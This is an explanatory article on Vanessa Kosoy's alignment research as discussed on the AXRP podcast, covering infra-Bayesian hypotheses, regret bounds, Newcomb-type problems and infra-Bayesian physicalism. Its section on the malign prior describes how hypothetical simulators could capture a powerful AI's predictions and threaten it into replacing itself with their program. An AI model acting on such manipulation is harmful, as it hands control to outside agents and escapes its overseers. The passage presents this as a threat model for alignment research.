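# Vanessa Kosoy's AXRP interviews and the case for theory-first AI alignment research

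## The two interviews, the research programme and how Kosoy works

Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to do what people want. She thinks the field most needs a mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it learns, exact enough to prove, from assumptions stated in advance, that an AI design is safe. She has explained parts of that work in two interviews with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Both interviews are mostly about the mathematics and the reasons for it. She argues explicitly against relying on experiment in a later interview with Will Petillo, for the video series *Guardians of Alignment*, and in her written research agenda.

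Filan launched AXRP in December 2020. He interviews researchers about their papers and how the work might make an AI catastrophe less likely, as he explains in *About*. According to METR's profile *Daniel Filan*, he finished a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2024 and now works on risk assessment at METR, which evaluates AI models.

Episode 5, Filan's *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, came out on 10 March 2021. It covers a theory that Kosoy built with Alex Appel, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent plans for the worst of them. Episode 14, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, followed on 5 April 2022 and covers an extension of the theory to agents that describe the world from outside and then look for themselves in it. These seem to be Kosoy's only two interviews on *AXRP*. Filan's list of the first 49 numbered episodes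 includes no others with her, and episode 50, released in August 2026, is with the forecaster Eli Lifland. No newer episode with her had turned up by early December.

Kosoy came to alignment from industry. At the time of both episodes, she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on existential risk from AI, and had more than 15 years of software engineering experience. She told Petillo that she has a bachelor's degree in mathematics, worked mostly on computer vision, and discovered the field by chance through a paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. She became convinced of the danger when she saw that it could be expressed mathematically. An agent can be described as something that maximizes a utility function representing its values, and nothing in the mathematics makes that function suit humans. She now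 leads research at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa. Her thesis and her alignment research are the same work, according to MATS's profile *Vanessa Kosoy*.

### Agents, hypotheses and regret

In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. She counted humans and any aliens as agents, as well as AI programs. The closest established theory is that of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and gradually learns which ways of acting bring reward. In the classical version the agent is, as she told Filan in 2021, "just two channels, input and output". A year later she called this the cybernetic picture and objected to its fixed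 boundary between agent and environment, which leaves no way to represent someone building, altering or destroying the agent.

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a candidate description of the world. In the ordinary theory, a hypothesis gives a probability for each observation the agent might make after each action. The prior is the weights the agent gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. After each observation, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave that observation a higher probability.

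Take a clinic that must choose between two treatments, one patient at a time. On one hypothesis treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and B cures 40 per cent; on the other the figures are reversed. Say A really is better. Each patient who gets B then costs a fifth of a cure on average, so a clinic that gives B to 50 patients before it settles on A has lost ten cures. That loss is its regret. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write it for $T$ rounds as

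$$R_T = T\,V^{*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $V^{*}$ is what the best choice earns per round for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. (In their own setting $V^{*}$ is a worst-case value, but the form of the definition is the usual one.) A regret bound is a proof that this number stays under some limit whichever hypothesis is true. The limit has to grow more slowly than $T$ to be worth much. If regret never exceeds $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and at most 0.01 after 10,000, and it makes sense to say that the agent has learned.

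### Why the true world is missing from the list

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that virtually all reinforcement learning theory assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. The case where none does is called non-realizability. She regards it as normal for a real agent, and adding more hypotheses would not fix it.

Part of the trouble is that the world can be more complex than any hypothesis an agent can use. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her current research plan, that an agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each one usually has to be simple enough to simulate. In episode 5 she called the ordinary Bayesian agent dogmatic because all its hypotheses are computationally simple, which makes it wrongly certain that the world is simple too.

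The agent itself adds to the problem. Because it has to work with all its hypotheses, it needs more computation than any one of them, and is therefore, in her words to Filan, "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". She also made the point without complexity theory, saying that nobody can reliably tell you what you are about to do, because you might listen and do the opposite. This is compatible with her remark in episode 14 that a program can always get its own source code by a standard trick called quining, since having a program's source code is not enough to know what it will output without running it.

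Worlds that contain a predictor pose another problem. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent cannot simulate it back, because Alice simulating Bob simulating Alice never finishes. Kosoy and Pathak give a version of the problem that doesn't involve simulation. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if both play such a strategy, both assumptions are false. The grain-of-truth problem, as game theorists call it, is to find a broad, natural class that contains its own successful learner. Kosoy and Pathak consider it still open. The best-known partial solution gives the players "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that let agents reason about one another without the infinite loop. Kosoy objects, in episode 5 and again in her agenda, that all the agents must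 share the same oracle, which amounts to someone having coordinated their designs beforehand.

If a Bayesian agent's hypotheses include the true one, a theorem on the "merging of opinions" ensures that its predictions converge to what actually happens. There is in general no such guarantee when the true hypothesis is missing, except in worlds that settle into a stable statistical pattern. But Kosoy pointed out to Filan that the interesting things happen before a system settles.

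In episode 14 she described how the damage can spread. In her example, the world is a string of bits, and some hypothesis predicts the even bits correctly, but none predicts the odd bits correctly. The agent may fail to learn even the even bits, because Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis on everything it predicts. Suppose the even bits are always 0 and a third of the odd bits are 1. Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits but gives each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1. Hypothesis B gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1 and wrongly gives each even bit a 10% chance. Each pair of bits moves the odds towards B by a factor of about two on average, so the agent becomes nearly certain of B, even though B is wrong about the even bits.

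A learner with a bad list may still succeed. Kosoy told Petillo that neural networks succeed on a lot of real-world problems although nobody has a good theory of why. But nobody can be sure when the success will stop.

In 2021, Filan asked how big a problem it is for alignment when a reinforcement learner cannot represent the world it operates in. Kosoy gave three reasons for caring. First, she wants to clear up confusion about what it even means for a learner to operate in such a world. Second, she wants alignment to be provable in some mathematical model, and a proof that assumes the true world is among the hypotheses would not cover any AI that people are likely to build. Third, the same problem recurs in embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the physical world), in self-improvement, where an agent must reason about itself, and in decision theory, where Newcomb-type problems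 feature something that predicts the agent's choices. Filan took coping with unrepresentable worlds and coping with predictors to be separate benefits of Kosoy's theory. She answered that the second is a special case of the first, because an agent cannot predict whatever is predicting it.

The wish for proofs will persuade only people who already want them. A better argument is that the same obstacle recurs in so many places. This implies that a single fix should help with problems researchers had been treating separately, which others can check.

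### From AIXI to a theory of agents

That repair belongs to a larger programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy first set out in 2018. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says it should eventually produce rigorous analysis of how unaligned AI could do harm, and proofs that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions.

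Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI begins with the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable world and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate, a formal version of Occam's razor. It updates by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. No computer can run AIXI, but Kosoy keeps it as a toy model and builds her agenda around its flaws, which fall under five headings.

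Computation is the obvious obstacle. Restricting the prior to programs that run within some time limit typically makes the agent computable but still far too slow. Researchers have efficient methods for some small, well-structured worlds, but those worlds are too limited to model the real one and contain no irreversible mistakes.

Kosoy also objects that AIXI does best only on average over a huge collection of hypothetical worlds, which doesn't guarantee that it will do well in the actual one. She wants regret bounds, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies three obstacles to them. The first is traps. Suppose that in one world action A leads forever to a good outcome and action B forever to a bad one, while in another world the reverse is true. The first action can't be undone, so no learner can guarantee low regret in both worlds. The second, subtler obstacle is that even simple worlds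 can take a long time to learn. A terminal that gives a reward only for the right 40-bit password is a very simple world, but finding the password takes about 550 billion guesses on average. The third is non-realizability, which means that the true world is not among the learner's hypotheses. AIXI has this problem even with unlimited computing power, because it considers only computable worlds, and a world that contains another AIXI is not computable.

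The other three headings concern what an agent is and what it can want. AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, and Kosoy's example is the number of people who suffer from malaria. AIXI also judges the simplicity of a hypothesis by how briefly one can describe the agent's own inputs and actions. Physicists judge it by the equations for particles or fields, and getting from those to the pixels of a camera takes a very complicated translation (the "bridge rules"). Kosoy calls this fault Cartesian privilege, because the agent treats its own vantage point as special. Finally, AIXI defines an ideal agent and gives little help in recognizing a flawed one, such as a human whose values an AI is supposed to learn. Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so a theory needs some further principle for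 identifying what an agent actually wants.

Episode 5 addresses non-realizability. Episode 14 addresses Cartesian privilege and, to some extent, values that reach beyond observation. The two episodes leave out much of the agenda. They mention traps and computational demands only in passing, and barely discuss the problem of recognizing flawed agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy complains that people often conflate the programme with infra-Bayesianism. She lists two other approaches to non-realizability alone. One is to look for guarantees that simplicity priors might give even when the true hypothesis is not among those available. The other is to accept doing nearly as well as the closest available hypothesis would allow. She does not see how to get her results on Newcomb-type problems, or physicalism, from either approach.

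### How Kosoy works

Towards the end of episode 14, Filan asked Kosoy how she does research. She said her goal is "causing AI not to kill everyone", and she derives smaller questions from it, often about things people find confusing. She picks one and tries to turn it into mathematics, making the strongest simplifying assumptions she can think of without making the model trivial. Her test is whether she can prove something that takes real work and does not simply follow from her definitions.

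Once she has a theorem of that sort, she tries to remove its assumptions step by step. Sometimes the mathematics leads to a conclusion that makes no sense for her purpose, and she revises the model. At other times, playing with the formalism suggests a better way to think about the informal idea. Each line of work starts by assuming the other problems away, so the lines have to merge as she removes those assumptions. She hopes they will eventually form "a grand, big theory of AI and AI alignment".

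In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy recommends starting from plausible assumptions, without fully defending each one, and judging the resulting theory by whether it is rich, fits with other bodies of knowledge, explains things and proves useful in practice. So when critics say that humans have no utility functions, she asks them for a better alternative, or for a concrete problem that requires one. This is a reasonable way to run a young science, but it is harder to apply here than in most, because the agents that worry her most do not exist yet and practical usefulness will take the longest to judge.

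Her work on bandits shows the method over several years. In a bandit problem, like the clinic's, only what the learner has found out carries over from one round to the next, so there are no traps. In 2021 she told Filan that a first paper would probably prove regret bounds for simple cases of this kind. She later proved a bound that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ for an infra-Bayesian version of the problem, ignoring how long the learner's calculations would take, and her 2023 agenda listed computation time as a question for further research. Kosoy and Pathak addressed that question in October 2026. They found a special case in which an efficient algorithm gets regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, but they also proved that several small generalizations of it are NP-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. Some simplifying assumptions will therefore be harder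 to remove, and she would have to find different ones to make progress on those generalizations.

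## Infra-Bayesianism: planning for the worst case over a set of probabilities

The Bayesian agent in Kosoy's example could miss the rule about the even bits because each of its hypotheses also had to assign probabilities to the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd bits open. The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all probability distributions under which that rule is certain to hold. Depending on the distribution, the odd bits may be random, follow the binary digits of pi, or form a sequence that no computer could generate.

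Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian could not average over such a set. She answered that averaging produces a single distribution that assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. The agent also has to compute with that distribution, which brings back the assumption that the whole world is simple.

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over sets of probability distributions. If one of these sets contains the true world, the agent can learn this and use it. The prior must still include such a set, but this is a much weaker requirement than before, because a set can be as broad as you like. However, a very broad set gives the agent little reason to prefer one action to another.

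### The worst-case rule

The sets are convex, so if two distributions belong to a set, every weighted average of them does too. They are also closed, so they include their own boundaries. Kosoy points out in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), that adding the averages and the boundary to a set leaves its worst-case expectations unchanged. For a single bit, a distribution is the probability of a 1, and a closed convex set is an interval, such as the one from 0.3 to 0.45 that Kosoy gave Filan as an example.

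Given a set $K$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in K}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}^{\pi}[U]$$

Suppose a bet pays 10 if the bit is 1. With Kosoy's interval, the bet is worth 3 in the worst case, so the agent prefers a sure 3.5. A Bayesian who uses the midpoint, 0.375, expects 3.75 and takes the bet. The opposite bet, which pays 10 if the bit is 0, is worth 5.5 to the agent because its worst case is at the other end of the interval. The agent's values for the two bets add up to 8.5, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to 10.

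With several sets, the agent takes the worst case inside each one and averages the results using its prior.

Kosoy told Filan that she had built on imprecise probability, which economists already used, and that the main novelty was bringing it to reinforcement learning. Kosoy and Pathak note that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. The rule also fits the results of a well-known experiment with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 balls in an unknown mix. For each urn, people usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally, but they pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. No prior can explain this, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on an urn must add up to $100. If the share of red in the unknown urn can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on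 that urn is worth $40 under the worst-case rule.

People behave this way, but that doesn't make it wise. A bettor can avoid the discount by tossing a coin to choose the colour, since the chance of winning is then one half whatever the mix. Kosoy makes the general point in her thesis that randomizing can strictly improve a decision under the worst-case rule, which it never does for a Bayesian.

Planning for the worst case need not make an agent timid, because more than one of its hypotheses can be true at once. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that a learner with low regret on all the true hypotheses does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees, or better. Suppose the bit is 1 in 42 per cent of rounds, and the list contains two true hypotheses, the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 and the interval from 0.4 to 0.45. An agent planning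 with only the wider interval would take the sure 3.5, but on the narrower one the bet is worth at least 4, so a learner with low regret has to average about 4 or more.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent that updates its set of distributions in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each one separately, can abandon its own plan when new evidence arrives.

Suppose you toss a fair coin and draw a ball from an urn of red and black balls, where the share of red is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. On tails, you get 10 if the ball is black. On heads, you choose between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 if the ball is red. Before the toss, planning to bet has an expected payoff of 5 whatever the share of red, because a higher share raises the expected payoff on heads as much as it lowers the one on tails. Planning to take the sure 4 has an expected payoff of only 3.5 in the worst case, so you plan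 to bet. If the coin lands heads and you update each distribution separately, you stop counting the tails payoff. The bet's expected payoff is now 3 in the worst case, and the sure 4 looks better, although you have learned nothing about the urn.

Kosoy's example was counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that can predict everything you do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $499,950 on average, while refusing earns nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates in the ordinary way considers only the $100 loss and refuses.

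One solution is never to update and to follow a policy chosen at the start. Kosoy and Appel wanted an update rule that would lead to the same choices. They attached two numbers to each distribution in the set. The first, a scale factor, is the prior probability of the agent's present branch. The second, an added constant, is the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. In the urn example, if the share of red is $r$, the scale factor after heads is ½ and the constant is $5(1-r)$. The bet is then worth $5r + 5(1-r) = 5$ and the sure 4 is worth $2 + 5(1-r)$, or 3.5 in the worst case, the same values as before the toss. In counterfactual mugging, the constant is $500,000 for an agent that pays and zero for one that refuses, so the agent pays.

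The drawback is that the update no longer depends on the evidence alone. Kosoy told Filan that it also depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if things had gone differently. She has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had an equivalent update rule.

Kosoy prefers a more abstract description of the same objects. An ordinary probability distribution is a rule for computing expected values. The rule is linear, so half of one bet plus half of another is worth the average of their values. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be any rule for valuing bets that never assigns a lower value to a better payoff and that values a mixture at least as highly as the average of its parts. In the example with one bit, the two bets were worth 3 and 5.5, which average 4.25, but half of each is worth 5 because it pays 5 with certainty.

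### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The second contains $1,000. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because your choice can't change what is already in them. But people who take only the first box get the $1,000,000.

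Kosoy's agent cannot adopt the hypothesis "Omega predicts what I will do", because hypotheses in reinforcement learning only describe what the agent observes after each action. But it can have Knightian uncertainty about Omega's prediction, so its set of probabilities allows for either prediction. Kosoy then adds the strange condition that a false prediction leads to infinite utility.

| Your choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
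|---|---|---|---|
| First box only | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Omega is never wrong in the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right and takes one box. Nothing the agent sees can contradict the strange clause, because Omega is never actually wrong.

Filan thought the infinite utility looked like a hack. Kosoy and Appel had since found a more natural reading, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the clause means that a false prediction is impossible under this hypothesis. The LessWrong post *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* gets the same effect with finite numbers. It scores outcomes by losses between 0 and 1 and lets probabilities sum to less than one. The missing probability is the probability of a contradiction,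 and it adds nothing to the loss.

The post also covers a case where evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal decision theory, does badly. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, so it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In this case, there is a 1 per cent chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether you have termites, and can predict what you will do, writes you a letter. It says that either you have no termites and will pay him $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. He sends the letter only if it is true. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is a sign that there are no termites, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. Paying does nothing about the termites, so people who pay lose $10,990 on average, while people who refuse lose $10,000.

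Kosoy told Filan that her theory "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, then corrected this to a very large class of them. Her guarantee applies to repeated play. If the right hypothesis is in the prior and the problem meets a condition explained below, the agent's payoff converges to that of updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before any evidence arrives. Philosophers usually discuss Newcomb's problem as a single encounter, where the agent has no chance to learn and its answer depends on what it already believed.

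### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes before you choose. Omega fills the big box only if it predicts that you would take only that box if you saw it was full. People who would do so get the million dollars.

Suppose the agent plans to take only the big box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty. Omega might wrongly predict that the agent would take both on seeing a full box. It then leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees a full one and the prediction is never tested. A false prediction no longer leads to a contradiction, so the worst case is an empty box and $1,000. The plan to take both boxes whatever happens has the same worst case, so the agent is indifferent between the two plans, even though the first earns $1,000,000 and the second $1,000 when Omega predicts correctly.

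The trouble disappears if Omega's decision depends on what you would do on seeing an *empty* box. If you would take only the big box even then, leaving it empty would prove Omega's prediction wrong, so Omega has to fill it.

Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudo-causality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on its choices in situations with probability zero. In the LessWrong post's version, a problem fails the condition if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy. Taking both boxes from a full display is such a policy, because an agent that would do so never sees one. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because heads comes up half the time. According to a theorem stated in the post, when the condition holds and in the limit of a very patient agent, the agent's best policies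 in its own model are also best in the actual problem.

One can treat pseudo-causality as a test of which problems are fair, since no decision theory could beat an Omega that punishes agents just for using that theory. Kosoy told Filan that this might be good enough, but she wasn't sure. But transparent Newcomb seems fair, because Omega responds only to what the agent would choose, and an agent could win by committing in advance to taking one box.

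One of the two known repairs gives the impossible situations infinitely small probabilities, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other adds noise, for example by having the big box come out full 1 per cent of the time even when Omega expects the agent to take both. If Omega keeps making that prediction about an agent that would take one box, the chance that 500 rounds pass without exposing the error is under 1 per cent. A persistently mistaken Omega is therefore no longer the worst case, and with enough rounds the agent learns to take one box.

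The agent can't make Omega noisy, but it can randomize its own actions. Filan didn't see how that would help, since Omega could still leave the box empty and its prediction would never be tested. In Kosoy's model, Omega predicts the action the agent intends, a biased coin occasionally switches that action to the other one, and the contents of the box depend on the resulting action. The box is therefore sometimes full when Omega expected the agent to take both, which tests the prediction. The agent loses a little utility this way. Learning algorithms often need some randomness anyway to explore, but Kosoy called both repairs "a little hacky" and saw no deep philosophical reason for adding noise.

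### From promises to proved bounds

When Kosoy told Filan about her plans for a first paper on regret bounds, she had bounds only for toy settings. Besides bandits, she mentioned Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The papers that followed cover both and describe the set-based versions as "imprecise" or "robust".

| Paper | Setting | Regret, leaving out logarithmic and some geometric factors | Efficient algorithm? |
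|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, May 2024 | Linear bandits | $Z^2\sqrt{WT}$ | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy, June 2025 | Linear bandits | $Z\sqrt{WT}$ | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy, June 2025 | Markov decision processes played in episodes | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026 | A special case of linear bandits | $\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem | Yes |

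$T$ is the number of rounds or episodes, $Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and $W$ is the number of linear constraints that each hypothesis places on the outcomes. In the third row, $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ is the number of states, and $A$ is the number of actions.

The thesis gives an example of such a hypothesis. An algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day, and residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown. The split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves, so the hypothesis fixes the expected total and leaves the split open. Ordinary bandit theory assumes that each setting of the lights has a fixed average result, which is false here. The usual alternative, adversarial bandit theory, drops that assumption but requires the reward to vary regularly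 with the setting, which it may not do because drivers may change their habits abruptly. Kosoy's bound still holds, with regret growing roughly as the square root of the number of days.

The bound is also weaker because it compares the learner with the best result it could guarantee against the worst drivers the hypothesis allows, whereas adversarial bandit theory compares it with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy have a good reason to accept the lower standard, since for some robust Markov decision processes, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

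Their algorithm makes its predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits reliably if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from it. The total wealth in the market never changes, so no bettor can profit forever, and this limits how wrong the predictions can be over time. Another bettor profits whenever the market expects too much reward. For Markov decision processes, the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for the new one. Over a million episodes, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring the bounds' other terms. But each episode starts afresh, so the result doesn't cover a mistake that ruins everything after it.

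Such mistakes are central to a dispute over which environments an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. In an online exchange, another researcher suggested that the conditions for learning were still largely unknown. Kosoy agreed that the question needed more work, but thought something like the absence of traps was clearly enough. She pointed out that if there are finitely many hypotheses and the world resets after each episode, a standard bandit algorithm can treat each hypothesis as an arm and learn which one to follow.

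Infinite lists are harder. The password terminal has no traps, but if the password can be any length, no single regret bound covers every possible password. Appel and Kosoy replace the rule of thumb with a number they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. It measures, roughly, how much a learner must risk losing in a round when any hypothesis within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its current beliefs might be true. If this number shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the learner can estimate well enough, its regret grows more slowly than $T^p$ for some $p$ below one. If the number shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve that. This settles much of the dispute, but only for worlds that reset.

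Being learnable in principle is of little use if the calculations take too long. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm works when the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about the constraints, picks the action with the best worst case given that ellipsoid, and repeats the action until the average outcome strays too far outside the ellipsoid. It then enlarges the ellipsoid, which it needs to do only a logarithmic number of times. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$ themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$.

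If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, and the learner can't find the best action efficiently even if it knows the true hypothesis. This is a serious limitation because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy once you know the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

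Kosoy also applied the idea to prediction in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), where a hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for each case instead of a single label. A learner for this problem can be converted into one for "apple tasting", a known problem in which the learner gets feedback only when it predicts a 1. There is no simple conversion in the other direction.

In episode 5, Kosoy also hoped for results about games and logic. She believed one could prove that infra-Bayesian agents playing against one another would converge to rationalizable strategies, those that make sense given some reasonable belief about the other players. The regret bounds concern a single learner facing an adversary. This covers zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the worst-case rule fits well, but most interactions between agents aren't zero-sum. The link to logic comes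 from combining the sets that serve as hypotheses. Intersecting two of them works like "and", and taking the smallest convex set that contains both works like "or". Kosoy hoped that the resulting logic would be easier to compute with than classical logic, but told Filan that she and Appel hadn't proved anything about that.

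## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: an agent that looks for itself in the world

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave parts of the world unspecified, but its hypotheses describe only what it will observe after each action. It therefore still needs bridge rules to get from the laws of physics to its camera's pixels, a translation that Kosoy, talking to Filan, called "something monstrous".

If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel goes black. The agent could hypothesize that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. An agent that deals in pixels can describe this exception very briefly. A physicist would dismiss it, because specifying one camera in terms of particles takes an enormous amount of detail and there is no reason for the laws of nature to single out that camera.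 If the exception adds ten bits to the hypothesis, a simplicity prior gives the hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no amount of experience with an uncovered camera will lower that ratio.

An agent that defines everything by its own observations also takes its existence as given, so it can't ask where it came from. People, by contrast, favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they use the theory to predict that heavy antibiotic use will breed resistant bacteria.

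If bridge rules take a thousand bits to write down, an ideal learner with the Solomonoff prior makes roughly a thousand bits' worth of bad predictions while learning them, and then predicts as well as if it had known them all along. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) give two reasons why bridge rules may still be a problem. Practical learners can slow down much more than in proportion to the complexity of what they have to learn, as with the password terminal. And a few bad predictions may be enough to cause harm if one of the competing hypotheses is malicious.

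### The malign prior

Kosoy credits the argument about malicious hypotheses to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. The argument starts with a hypothetical universe with simpler physics than ours, whose inhabitants want to influence our world and know that we are building a powerful AI. They simulate what the AI sees and write the result somewhere easy to specify, such as their equivalent of an electron's spin. Two hypotheses then predict the AI's observations equally well. One places the AI on Earth and needs long bridge rules to get from physics to pixels. The other places it inside the simulation and needs only short bridge rules. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, a simplicity prior favours it by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and the AI becomes practically certain that it lives in a simulation.

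The simulators then control what the AI expects. They keep the simulation faithful until a moment they choose, then make it predict something wonderful if the AI replaces itself with a program they designed and something horrible if it doesn't. By the time the wonderful thing fails to happen, the AI has already replaced itself. Filan added that an AI that always obeys never finds out whether the threatened punishment was real. Kosoy argued that an AI that only makes forecasts is no safer, since the simulators could choose forecasts with irreversible consequences.

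She admitted that this sounds absurd, but said she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The argument's weak point is its arithmetic. The 100 bits are only an illustration, and the simulation hypothesis has to save more bits on bridge rules than it takes to specify the simulators' universe and their interest in this particular AI. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the AI must also be able to work out in some detail what the simulators want. Still, the towel is a problem for these priors even if no simulators exist.

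### Physics and programs

The remedy is to describe the world from outside and have the agent search for itself in it. A hypothesis is then a joint belief about physics and about programs. For physics, there is a set $\Phi$ of possible histories of the universe, in whatever terms suit the hypothesis, such as atoms, quantum fields or tennis balls. For programs, there is a set $\Gamma$, each element of which assigns an output to every program. With two programs that each output one bit, $\Gamma$ has four elements. Most elements of $\Gamma$ get some of the mathematics wrong, but an agent that hasn't run a program may not know which ones. (Programs that never halt get an output too. This does no harm, because nothing the agent sees could contradict it.)

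The belief is again a convex set, but over pairs of a physical history and an assignment of outputs to programs. It has to cover both jointly because they are connected. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen is the program's output.

The bridge transform adds a third component, a subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$ containing the assignments of outputs that the physical history leaves open. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives 63, the physical world contains the answer, perhaps because someone did the calculation or laid out 63 objects in a grid. If one assignment in $\alpha$ gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer.

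Formally, let $\theta$ be a measure over triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)$, with total weight at most one and with $\gamma$ always in $\alpha$. It belongs to the bridge transform of a hypothesis $\Theta$ if

$$\theta_s(\gamma',\varphi)=\sum_{\substack{\gamma,\,\alpha:\ s(\gamma)=\gamma'\\ \gamma'\in\alpha}}\theta(\gamma,\alpha,\varphi)\quad\text{lies in }\Theta\text{ for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

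In words, if you swap the programs' outputs for any others that $\alpha$ leaves open, the hypothesis must still allow the result.

A program therefore counts as running when the world would look different if its output were different. One example is a single program that outputs 0 or 1, with a screen that shows the true output with probability 0.75.

| | Screen shows 0 | Screen shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
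| Output is 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Output is 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overlap adds up to 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that this is the highest probability that the program is not running, so the program is running with probability at least 0.5. This makes sense because the screen behaves exactly like one that shows the true output half the time and the result of a coin toss the other half. With a perfect screen, there is no overlap and the program is certainly running. The same is true of a screen that always shows the wrong digit, since its display depends on the output just as much.

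None of this works with ordinary probabilities because, as Kosoy explains in a comment on the post, more or less every program would count as running all the time under a Bayesian hypothesis. The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can sensibly ask whether the universe is running that program.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns its next action. Suppose that, given a red room as input, the program outputs which hand to raise. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent checks whether the world described by the hypothesis would look different depending on whether that output is "left" or "right". If it would, that world is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts, without needing bridge rules,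 that the agent will see a red room.

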